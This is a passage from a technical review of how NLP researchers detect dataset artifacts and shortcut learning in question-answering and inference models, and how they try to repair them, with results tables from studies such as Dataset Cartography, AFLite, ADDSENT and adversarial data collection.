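A high z means that the evidence for a pattern is strong, not that the pattern is strong. A word that is correct 26% of the time instead of 25% would reach a z of 5 after about 47,000 occurrences. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore pushes more words over the threshold. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source and, whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels, discards the example with probability r. The word then appears with the other label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining cases, or 56% if r is 0.2. That share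 stays the same as the dataset grows, but the standard error shrinks, so z rises.

Gardner's group tested whether models pick up these weaker patterns by giving fine-tuned models inputs of a single word. For each SNLI label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher with the high-z words than with the low-z words. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points. Because one-word inputs are unnatural, this test shows what a model associates with a word but not how much the word matters in a full sentence.

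### Is every predictive word an artifact?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the z-test doesn't distinguish between two kinds of words. If "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive ratings in a set of restaurant reviews, the test flags both. But changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. Eisenstein argues that the correlations worth removing are those like "pizza", where the word predicts the label even though replacing it would not change the label. Sorting words this way takes knowledge of the task that word counts can't provide.

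Hardly any natural text would pass the test that no single part of a sentence predicts the label. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi. For no part of a sentence to predict the rating, reviewers must like both foods equally and use negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. People write "delicious" far more often than "not disappointing", so "delicious" will predict a good review in any ordinary collection.

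Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting real reviews, but they want to control for it when testing whether a model understands language, so part of the dispute is about what a dataset is for. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. "Good" is of the second kind, because a model needs the word but must also notice a "not" in front of it.

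The RACE results do not fully fit either position. Changing "is" to "may be" can make a false option true, so "may" is a legitimate cue by Eisenstein's criterion. But a pupil who always picks the option containing "may" is answering without reading the passage.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that removing every such correlation would also fail. Their example is a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the z-test finds no correlation between single words and labels. A model can still memorize the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean labeling "very good" negative as often as positive, which would leave nothing to learn.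 Longer texts would also leave nothing to learn if every combination of words were balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

They also think some of these correlations are worth keeping. "Who is the president of the U.S.?" has a sensible default answer when nobody mentions a year or a television series, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn such defaults.

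A person can judge whether a pattern is a problem when that requires knowledge of the task. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a visual tool for this, *ShortcutLens*, with the designers of a Chinese dataset on spatial descriptions. The designers had been surprised to see simple models match human scores. The tool looks for patterns of one word, or of two words a fixed distance apart, including their parts of speech. For example, the pattern "the", any word, then "will" matches "The men will all leave". The tool keeps patterns that cover many examples and usually occur with the same label. An expert then reads the matching sentences and decides which patterns are a problem. The tool handles single sentences, so it would not detect that a question repeats the words of its passage.

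### Recording how a model learns each example

Word tests miss artifacts that nobody can express as a word or phrase. Another approach is to train a model and look for the examples it finds suspiciously easy. Partial-input baselines do this with part of the input removed. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use complete examples and follow each one through training. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they record the probability p that the model gives to the correct label. Over E epochs, this gives two numbers for each example:

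confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability: σ = √((1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²)

Three invented examples show how the numbers divide a dataset.

| Probability of the correct label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

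Most examples in the four datasets that Swayamdipta's group mapped were easy to learn. One of these datasets was QNLI, a version of SQuAD in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The group trained RoBERTa on different thirds of QNLI and tested it on ordinary questions and on questions derived from Jia and Liang's misleading sentences.

| Training data | Ordinary test (%) | Misleading sentences (%) |
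|---|---|---|
| All of QNLI | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Hardest third | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 93.8 | 83.9 |

A model trained on the ambiguous third scored 2.2 points higher on misleading sentences than one trained on the full dataset, which suggests that the model had been learning something unhelpful from the easy examples. Gardner and colleagues found more direct evidence when they ran their z-test on the ambiguous part of SNLI and it flagged far fewer words than in a random sample of the same size.

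Measures of how easily a model learns an example can't distinguish examples that contain artifacts from those that are simply easy. Some easy examples are also necessary for training. When Swayamdipta's group trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, a dataset of common-sense puzzles about pronouns, the model did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough to make training work.

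The hard region should contain the anti-shortcut examples, but it also contains labeling mistakes. The group trained a small classifier to spot wrong labels from the confidence score and checked 100 examples from each of two datasets by hand. Of the WinoGrande examples that the classifier flagged, 67% were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it passed. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. Keeping the hardest examples of a dataset as its "artifact-free" core therefore also keeps many of its errors.

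### Filtering out predictable examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, goes further and deletes the examples that a simple classifier can predict. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analyzed it and applied it to other datasets. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data, then discard that part. For WinoGrande, this took 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
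2. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers, its *embedding*.
3. Split the examples at random into a training part and a held-out part, train a linear classifier on the embeddings of the first, and predict the labels of the second. Repeat this with many different splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were right. An example held out 20 times and predicted correctly 19 times scores 0.95.
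5. Delete a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples above some threshold, and go back to step 3. Stop when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

An earlier version of adversarial filtering retrained the large model in every round. AFLite computes the embeddings once, so each round only has to train linear classifiers, which takes little compute.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which points contained an artifact. They arranged points in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, and gave 75% of them an extra feature that revealed their class. AFLite removed most of the points with that feature.

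On SNLI, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. A random sample of 92,000 gave 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. On QNLI, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.7%. A large drop is unsurprising, because AFLite used RoBERTa's own embeddings to decide what to delete. A model given only the answer sentence provides a more informative test, and it lost just 4.5 points on QNLI, from 63.9% to 59.4%. A partial-input baseline therefore could not detect most of what the filter removed, which may have been examples solvable by matching words between question and sentence, or questions that are legitimately easy.

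AFLite can't tell examples with artifacts from genuinely easy ones, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may delete the easy ones too. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite outputs a list of examples without explaining what made them predictable. Gardner and colleagues add that deleting whole examples because of one feature can remove that feature from the dataset. For example, nearly all SNLI hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, so a filter might leave a dataset in which the word hardly occurs.

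Filtering also removes only the patterns that the filtering model can detect. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that HellaSwag was filtered until the best model scored 47%, but a larger model soon reached 93%. Some of that rise must be real improvement, but some may come from patterns the filter missed.

### Tracing predictions back to the training data

Researchers can trace a trained model's mistake back to the training examples that influenced it. *Influence functions* estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been given more weight. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied them to the shortcut of treating a hypothesis as true when it repeats the premise's words. If a model uses this shortcut on a test item, the training examples with the most influence on its prediction should also have hypotheses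 that share many words with their premises.

A list of influential examples still leaves the reader to guess what they have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, therefore combine influence with feature attribution, the family of methods that includes integrated gradients. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of test examples, preferably difficult ones.
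2. For each prediction, find the most influential training examples, and within those, the words that gave them their influence.
3. Count which words come up unusually often, or display the words as a heat map so that a person can spot a broader pattern.
4. Edit the suspected feature in the test examples and see whether the predictions change.

Pezeshkpour's group tested combined methods on IMDB film reviews, some of which contain a rating such as "8/10". Changing good ratings to 1 and bad ones to 10 flipped 38% of the model's predictions, so the model clearly used the ratings. The best combined method put a rating among its top five words for 99% of the test reviews, and integrated gradients alone did so for 78%. The z-test's top five words for the whole dataset included no ratings, though its top ten included some. The comparison with the z-test favors the combined method, because the group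 ran that method only on test reviews that contained a rating.

In BoolQ, the method suggested an artifact that nobody had reported, the structure of the question. For the test question "is the gut the same as the stomach?", one influential training question was "is the gut the same as the small intestine?" Attribution on the test question alone did not reveal this pattern because it is visible only when the two questions are compared.

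Exact influence functions require too much computation for large models, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues used approximations based on BERT's last layer. They regard the first step, choosing difficult examples, as the hardest. If those examples don't involve the artifact, the later steps won't reveal it.

### Discovering patterns without a template

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, automated the search and removed the human judge. Their method does not need a template, meaning a prior decision about what a shortcut looks like, such as "a single word" or "a negation". It has three steps:

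1. Take an example and hide its words one at a time, starting with the least important according to integrated gradients. Stop when the prediction changes. The words that were still visible just before the change form a pattern, such as "don't" and "like" for a negative review.
2. In a second dataset for the same task, find the examples containing those words, and measure how often the model gives the label that the pattern suggests.
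3. Call the pattern a shortcut if the model usually gives that label in the second dataset, is usually right when it does so in the original dataset, and does worse on the second dataset's examples with the pattern than on that dataset overall.

Haraguchi's group left reading comprehension for later work, so the closest test uses language inference. They examined a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and used ANLI, a harder inference dataset designed to mislead models, as the second dataset.

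| Words in the hypothesis | Label | Model gives this label in ANLI (%) | Correct in MultiNLI (%) | Change in F1 on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | Contradiction | 80.3 | 99.3 | −9.0 |
| soon | Might be true | 64.1 | 100.0 | −6.5 |
| is, always | Might be true | 60.8 | 96.6 | −5.2 |
| not | Contradiction | 55.0 | 94.5 | −55.6 |

Gururangan's work on SNLI had already identified the negation words, which is some evidence that the method works. "Soon" and "is always" were new. On sentiment, the method flagged "worst" as a shortcut for negative and "Excellent" for positive, mostly because many neutral product reviews contain both praise and complaints. These are again the kind of cue Eisenstein considers legitimate, and whether to call them artifacts remains unsettled even with an automated method.

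A drop in F1 may also mean that the examples with "not" are harder. Each pattern is a set of particular words, so the method can't find shortcuts based on word overlap or answer position, which matter most in extractive question answering. Haraguchi and colleagues had no list of the model's true shortcuts to check their results against.

Reading-comprehension researchers have also looked for shortcuts by testing the separate steps needed to answer a question. Ho and colleagues describe experiments in which models answered two-step questions correctly but got the separate steps wrong. Given that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, one model answered "Who is not an actor?" with "Mark". Such tests show that the model's reasoning is incomplete, but they do not identify which regularity in the data it relied on instead.

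### Why a score on another dataset is a weak detector

The simplest way to check a finished model is to run it on a different dataset for the same task. If the model learned only the artifacts of its training data, its score should drop sharply. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* with ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, half of them among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

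They ranked the models by their scores on other datasets and, separately, by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to the question's words or taking the first name that fits "who". They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy from shortcut examples to anti-shortcut examples in SQuAD's validation set.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half. They also trained a RoBERTa model on each dataset and measured how much each model relied on the same shortcuts.

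| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop for a model trained on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

A τ of 0.09 means that scores on Natural Questions ranked about 55% of model pairs in the same order as shortcut reliance did, barely better than chance. Scores on SQuAD's own validation set matched that order much more closely. With only ten models, the differences among the top four datasets are too small to trust, but the gap between them and the bottom two is large.

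Such a score can mislead in two ways. First, the other dataset may contain the same artifacts. Every model in the last column relied on SQuAD's shortcuts to some extent, even those not trained on its questions, so a shortcut learned from one dataset can raise a model's score on another. Second, a low score may have nothing to do with shortcuts. SearchQA's passages are search-engine results with markers between them, a format unfamiliar to a model trained on SQuAD. A DeBERTa model scored only 19.1% on SearchQA, while XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored 27.0%, although DeBERTa relied less on the five shortcuts (an average drop of 4.1%, against 4.8% for XLM-R).

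Štefánik and colleagues found no link between how well a dataset exposes shortcuts and how well it trains models to avoid them. TriviaQA was the best at exposing shortcuts but nearly the worst for training models to avoid them. As in Shinoda's experiments, harder questions may account for part of the measured reliance on shortcuts.

### A 2026 audit of truthfulness benchmarks

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, September 2026) tests benchmarks for language models using the approach that takes the least effort. One of these benchmarks is TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Other researchers had found that models could exploit its original multiple-choice version, so its designers released a new version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. The paper tests whether these two answers still look different.

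Namjoo's group described each answer with six features: the number of negations, whether it starts with one, the rate of hedging words, its length, the average length of its words, and how often words repeat. A simple linear classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers in the 790 pairs using these features, without seeing the question. Without the negation count, its accuracy was 62.5%. The group point out that "no" is often the right response to a misconception, so some of this signal comes from the subject matter, but a model with no knowledge of the subject can still use it.

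They then ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks and compared them by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.715. The highest was 0.973, for HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognize made-up answers. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3. MedHallu, a medical benchmark of the same kind, had an AUC of 0.821. The AUCs for BoolQ (0.525) and PIQA (0.509) were close to chance.

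To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Audit-Prune. It gives each pair of answers a score

b = Σ |β| · |Δ|

where Δ is the difference between the correct and incorrect answer on one feature, and β is the weight that the classifier gives to that feature. The sum includes only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset does on average. A pair whose correct answer has many more negations than its incorrect one therefore gets a high score. The algorithm removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, and repeats this until the AUC is at most 0.53. Finally, it puts back any pairs that it can restore without exceeding the limit.

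This left 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528, compared with 0.603 when AFLite cut the dataset to the same size. Audit-Prune was bound to get a lower AUC, since that is what it minimizes. A fairer test used 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and length typical of true ones. The researchers trained classifiers on top of nine existing language models, first with all of TruthfulQA and then with the cleaned version. Cleaning significantly improved five of them on the new pairs. The one based on Llama 3.2 rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, while training on random subsets of 476 pairs gave 24.2% on average. On 131 ordinary questions, cleaning made no reliable difference to any of the nine.

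These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Balepur and colleagues, who counted only 6% of TruthfulQA items as shortcuts. Balepur's group examined how strong models solve items without the question, while Namjoo's group checked whether the answers contain a giveaway at all. A benchmark can contain a giveaway that strong models hardly need. Namjoo and colleagues also found that 14 language models ranked similarly on the original and cleaned versions. The correlation was 0.915, within the range for random subsets of the same size.

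### What each method needs, catches and misses

The methods work best in combination. A word test or surface audit can identify a possible artifact before release, and a training run can show how much of the dataset is predictable for any reason. Perturbing the suspected feature can then establish whether a given model depends on it.

| Method | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word test | Texts and labels | Words that go with one answer too often, even slightly | Word combinations, overlap between question and passage |
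| Pattern mining with an expert | Texts, labels and the expert's time | Words and two-word patterns, sorted by relevance to the task | Longer patterns, overlap between texts |
| Surface-feature audit | Answer texts and a list of features | Differences in length, negation or hedging | Anything not on the list |
| Partial-input baseline | A training run for each part tested | Any clue contained in one part of the input | Clues that combine two parts |
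| Dataset cartography | One full training run | Groups of easy, ambiguous and hard examples | Why an example is easy or hard |
| AFLite | A fine-tuned model and many small classifiers | Predictable examples, including those with unsuspected artifacts | Which artifact is responsible, and whether there is one |
| Influence with feature attribution | A model, its training data and difficult test examples | Training words and patterns behind a prediction | Artifacts that the test examples don't involve |
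| Template-free discovery | A model and a second dataset | Sets of words that trigger a label | Overlap, answer position |
| Score on another dataset | A model and a second dataset | Some failures to generalize | Shared shortcuts, and the cause of a low score |
| Perturbations and contrast sets | A model and edited examples | Reliance on the edited feature | Features that nobody thought to edit |

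## Do better training data or methods cure the brittleness?

Once researchers know which artifact a model relies on, they can add training examples that contradict it. Jia and Liang tried this with their ADDSENT attack, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of a passage. They generated such a sentence for every SQuAD training question, skipping the step in which crowd workers correct the grammar, and trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples. Its F1 on the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its F1 on ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1.

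They then moved the misleading sentence to the front of the passage and changed the prepared false answers, for example replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, little better than the 34.3 scored by the model trained without altered examples. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers, two new shortcuts that work on every altered training example.

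### Varying the altered examples

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both regularities. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the misleading sentence at a random place in the passage and draws the false answer from all SQuAD answers of the right type. If the misleading sentence always came last, the last sentence would never contain the true answer. Random placement keeps the true answers spread over the passage almost exactly as they were before it was added.

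They trained a stronger descendant of BiDAF on data in which altered examples made up 20%. The table gives F1.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Sentence at random place | At start, new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With ADDSENT sentences | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

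Most of the improvement came from varying the position. A model trained with varied positions but the old fixed answers still scored 73.7 on the attack in the last column.

Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra inputs for each word, showing whether the other text contained a synonym or an antonym of it. Together with the varied training data, this raised F1 to 78.9 on the original attack and 84.5 on ordinary questions, so the repair now barely reduced performance on ordinary questions. Without the varied training data, the extra inputs hardly helped (44.6 on the attack), presumably because ordinary SQuAD questions rarely require a model to notice an antonym. About 64% of the remaining errors were on questions the model got wrong even without the misleading sentence.

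This fix is real but narrow. All the attacks in the table use false statements made with the ADDSENT recipe, and the model learned to reject such statements wherever they appear. Wang and Bansal did not test the model on reworded questions or on passages edited to change the answer.

### Altered tables written by a language model

Zhao and colleagues tried a similar repair for the table models that did badly on RobuT. Their method, LETA, prompts GPT-3 or Codex, a related model for programming, with five to ten worked examples of a type of alteration to generate new ones for the training set. A simple program shuffles the rows and columns. For comparison, they built a second training set with handwritten rules and an automatic word-replacement tool. The table shows accuracy on WikiTableQuestions.

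| Alteration in the test | TAPEX | TAPEX, rules | TAPEX, LETA | TAPAS | TAPAS, rules | TAPAS, LETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| Header synonym | 48.4 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| Row order | 45.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Column extension | 47.8 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 46.3 |
| Question, word level | 49.2 | 51.0 | 52.4 | 38.6 | 41.0 | 43.1 |
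| Question, sentence level | 49.5 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Mixed | 39.5 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 35.2 |

With LETA, TAPEX gained 3.2 points on questions with reworded terms and 2.5 on tables with shuffled rows, but lost 2.0 on the original questions. It recovered more than half of its drop from rewording but less than a quarter of its drop from shuffling.

On WikiTableQuestions, TAPAS recovered only 1.6 of the 7.4 points it had lost to shuffled rows. It did better on SQA, where training with a single shuffled copy of each table removed its net loss and even raised its score on the original tables. The gap may come from differences between the datasets or from LETA's training set, which apparently mixed all the types of alteration, but no experiment has separated these explanations.

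LETA's main advantage is its price. Zhao's group estimate that 100 reworded questions cost about $1.50 to generate, compared with $80 for human annotators. Two evaluators gave 90% of LETA's word-level rewordings an average score of at least 4 out of 5, close to the 96% for human ones. LETA did worse on table edits, where 63.5% of its extended columns reached that score, compared with 90% of human ones. Some mistakes also make the stored answer wrong, as when GPT-3 changed "in the 1900's" to "in the nineteenth century".

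These gains may overstate how well the method works. The worked examples for headers came from RobuT's own human-made alterations, and the categories of rewording came from an analysis of RobuT's questions. The test is therefore more like the attack on which BiDAF rose to 70.4 than the one on which it scored 39.2. A stricter test would be to leave one type of alteration out of training and check whether accuracy on it still improved.

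### Training a model alongside its shortcut

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the training method. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a *bias-only model*, which can use nothing but a known shortcut. For SQuAD, it scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, counting rare words more heavily, and treats all positions within a sentence alike. They then train the main model in combination with it. If bᵢ is the bias-only model's probability for answer i and pᵢ is the main model's, the combined probability is

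p̂ᵢ = pᵢbᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ

Training computes the loss from p̂ but changes only the main model, which later answers test questions by itself.

To see why this helps, suppose again that each passage has five sentences and that the first contains the answer for 90% of questions. The bias-only model gives the first sentence a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. If the main model gives all five sentences equal probability, the combined probabilities match the bias-only model's, so the main model can't lower the average loss by learning to prefer the first sentence. When the answer is in the third sentence, the combined probability for that sentence is only 0.48 even if the main model gives it 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. The loss on such questions stays high until the main model finds strong evidence in the text.

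The formula assumes that the shortcut and the remaining evidence are independent once the answer is known. This often isn't true, and the main model may then learn to cancel out the bias-only model's mistakes. A variant called *Learned-Mixin* therefore replaces bᵢ with bᵢ raised to the power g(x), a weight that the main model sets for each question x. On SQuAD the model set this weight close to zero (0.13 on average) and so went back to ordinary training. Clark and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the shortcut's contribution informative, and the average weight rose to 5.16.

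They tested the method on ADDSENT and on a version of TriviaQA rearranged so that models train on questions that aren't about locations and are tested only on questions that are. The bias-only model for TriviaQA receives only the types of the names in the passage. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and exact match for TriviaQA.

| Training method | Ordinary SQuAD | ADDSENT | ADDONESENT | Ordinary TriviaQA | TriviaQA locations |
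|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 42.5 | 53.9 | 59.3 | 41.2 |
| Less weight on questions the shortcut solves | 80.6 | 41.6 | 53.1 | 59.2 | 40.1 |
| Product of the two models | 78.6 | 47.2 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 44.4 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 75.9 | 51.8 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 47.8 |

The best method gained 9.3 points on ADDSENT and lost 4.7 on ordinary SQuAD questions. Some loss is expected, because the shortcut helps on those questions. The main model also learns little from questions that the bias-only model already answers, which effectively shrinks the training set.

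AddSentDiverse brought a far larger gain with a smaller loss of accuracy on the original SQuAD questions, but its training data contained attack sentences, which the method of Clark's group never uses. Clark's group still relied on knowledge of the attack. For the SQuAD results in the table, they chose a bias-only model that ignores pronouns and numbers because ADDSENT's sentences never share these with the question. With a simpler bias-only model, the best ADDSENT score was 48.3. They also chose the strength of the penalty by looking at test scores, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

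### Do these methods remove a shortcut or replace it?

A higher score on an attack doesn't show how the model now finds its answers. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2023) measured reliance on seven shortcuts directly. For each shortcut, the researchers compared a model's exact match on SQuAD validation examples that fit the shortcut with its exact match on examples that went against it. They resampled the questions many times and counted only the part of the gap that random variation was unlikely to explain. They also calculated the gap for SQuAD's human annotators, which suggested a considerable difference in difficulty between the two groups only for answer length.

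They then fine-tuned BERT to avoid six of the shortcuts, one at a time, using three methods:

- Resampling repeats training questions of the rarer kind until shortcut and anti-shortcut examples are equally common.
- Learned-Mixin works as above, but with another BERT model, trained from scratch on questions that fit the shortcut, as the bias-only model.
- Confidence regularization trains a new model to imitate an ordinary one, but with less confidence on questions that the shortcut answers.

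Only resampling reduced reliance on the targeted shortcut every time, even though a 50% share is well below the 70% to 90% at which Shinoda and colleagues found equal scores on shortcut and anti-shortcut examples for three other combinations of shortcut and dataset. Learned-Mixin reduced reliance most on average but often lowered accuracy on SQuAD.

The next table gives the average change in F1 on three other datasets across the six shortcuts. The last column gives the average increase in reliance on shortcuts that the training did not target, measured where each method worked best. Mikula and colleagues describe these figures as relative changes, so 0.31 presumably means 31%.

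| Method | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Growth in other shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.38 |
| Learned-Mixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 | 0.60 |
| Confidence regularization | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | 0.31 |

All three methods therefore moved some of the reliance elsewhere. A model that can no longer use one easy rule would plausibly turn to the next easiest, although the experiment does not test this explanation.

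Confidence regularization improves scores on the other datasets the most, but most of that gain comes from Natural Questions. Štefánik and colleagues later found that scores on Natural Questions are almost no guide to how much a model relies on SQuAD's shortcuts. In one case, the method was meant to stop BERT from choosing answers close to the question's words. The model's F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 points, but its reliance on the shortcut also grew by 1.1.

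The poor results for Learned-Mixin are less conclusive. Mikula's group tuned the settings for one shortcut and reused them for the rest, trained each model once, and found the method very sensitive to the choice of bias-only model. Tuning it separately for each shortcut might improve the results, but would add to training that already took about 3.5 times as long as usual.

### Questions written to fool a model

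Writing questions against a live model doesn't require a list of known shortcuts, as repairs to training do, because the writers look for weaknesses themselves. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers a Wikipedia passage and a model trained on SQuAD. The worker wrote a question and marked the answer, and the model answered too. If the word overlap between the two answers was above an F1 of 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. Otherwise the question went into the dataset.

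Bartolo and colleagues had workers write questions to fool one of three models, BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions for each. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44.0%. The successful questions overlapped less with their passages than SQuAD questions do. The longest sequence of words shared by question and passage averages two words in the RoBERTa set and three in SQuAD. The new questions also asked less often about dates, names and numbers, and more often about "why".

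Data collected against a weak model still helps a stronger one. On questions it could not answer when trained on SQuAD, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 39.9 after training on new questions written to defeat BiDAF, the weaker model, and 41.0 after training on new questions written to defeat RoBERTa itself. People scored 73.7 on the RoBERTa test set, so RoBERTa remained well below human performance. Some of the questions are also faulty or unclear. For 17% of those in the RoBERTa validation and test sets, none of three additional people gave the original answer, and the researchers removed these questions.

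Bartolo's group found that models trained on such questions did about as well on ordinary ones as models trained on SQuAD. But different workers had written the two kinds of data at different times, so in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 question writers to fool BERT, to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages and received the same base pay, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled a model.

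The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. The last column gives scores on the development set of Natural Questions, the source of the passages.

| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: questions written without a model | Test: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
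| Written without a model | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Training on questions that fooled BERT helped the model answer more questions of the same kind but worsened its performance on Natural Questions. Including the questions that failed to fool BERT removed nearly all of that decline and lost little of the benefit. This suggests that the decline comes from selecting only the questions that fool a model, which may be unusual or contain more errors, rather than from asking people to write difficult questions.

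Kaushik and colleagues then tested the models on datasets built by other researchers. On the three sets from Bartolo's group, RoBERTa scored 6.2 to 9.3 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On a collection of 12 varied datasets, models usually did worse after training on adversarial questions. Adding the original training data to each training set didn't change the general pattern.

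There is some evidence that adversarially collected data reduces reliance on shortcuts. When Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa on several datasets, AdversarialQA, from Bartolo's group, was the only one that made the model rely less than SQuAD did on every shortcut with a gap above the human level. Štefánik's group later measured only a small advantage over SQuAD. The models that the question writers tried to fool had learned SQuAD's shortcuts, so the writers would have worked around those. Kaushik's group found more numerical reasoning in the adversarial questions, so the writers may have replaced one uneven sample of questions with another.

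### Counterfactual edits as training data

A more targeted way to collect data is to have workers edit existing examples so that the correct answer changes, which produces *counterfactually augmented data*. The edits resemble those in contrast sets, but the edited examples are used for training instead of testing.

The main evidence is from language inference. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI examples. The score of a classifier given only the hypothesis fell from 69% to 44% after retraining on the original and revised data together, so the edits removed much of the artifact described by Gururangan's group. The table gives accuracy for models given both sentences.

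| Training data | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original examples | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 original and revised examples | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 original examples | 90.4 | 64.3 |

Training on the small mixed set gave better results on revised examples than training on 60 times as much ordinary data, but far worse results on original examples. The revised test examples came from the same editing procedure as the revised training examples, so the revised test is in-distribution for the edits.

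Editors who change as little as possible tend to make the same simple changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make looser, more varied edits to texts expressing an opinion. Training on the edited texts improved sentiment classification within and outside the original domain, in some settings more than training on human-written edits did. The paper does not establish that the method works for question answering.

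### How an edit becomes a new artifact

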